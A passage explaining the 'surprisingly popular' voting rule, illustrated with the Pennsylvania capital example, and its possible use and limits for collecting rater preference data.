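|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer, "yes", but this method picks "no" because more people chose it than the group predicted. The group underestimates "no" because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't. If the "yes" voters predict on average that 80 per cent will say yes, and the "no" voters predict 66 per cent, the average prediction across all voters is 75 per cent.

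To see why the rule works, suppose 80 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would say yes if it weren't. Voters who understand this but aren't sure which case is true will predict a "yes" vote between 65 and 80 per cent. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual "yes" vote is 65 per cent, which is below any such prediction. In Prelec, Seung and McCoy's experiments, on topics including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made fewer errors overall than a majority vote.

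The method requires one extra prediction from each rater, which provides information about shared biases that ordinary preference data lack. Existing datasets rarely include such predictions, so developers would have to collect them.

The rule also needs some voters who know the correct answer and realise that others don't. If a few raters have heard that India overtook China, they will answer "India" and predict that most people will say "China", so "India" can win with a small minority of the votes. If no rater has heard, they will all answer "China" and expect everyone else to do the same. Their votes and predictions would then be the same as when China was the correct answer, so no rule could use them to detect the change.
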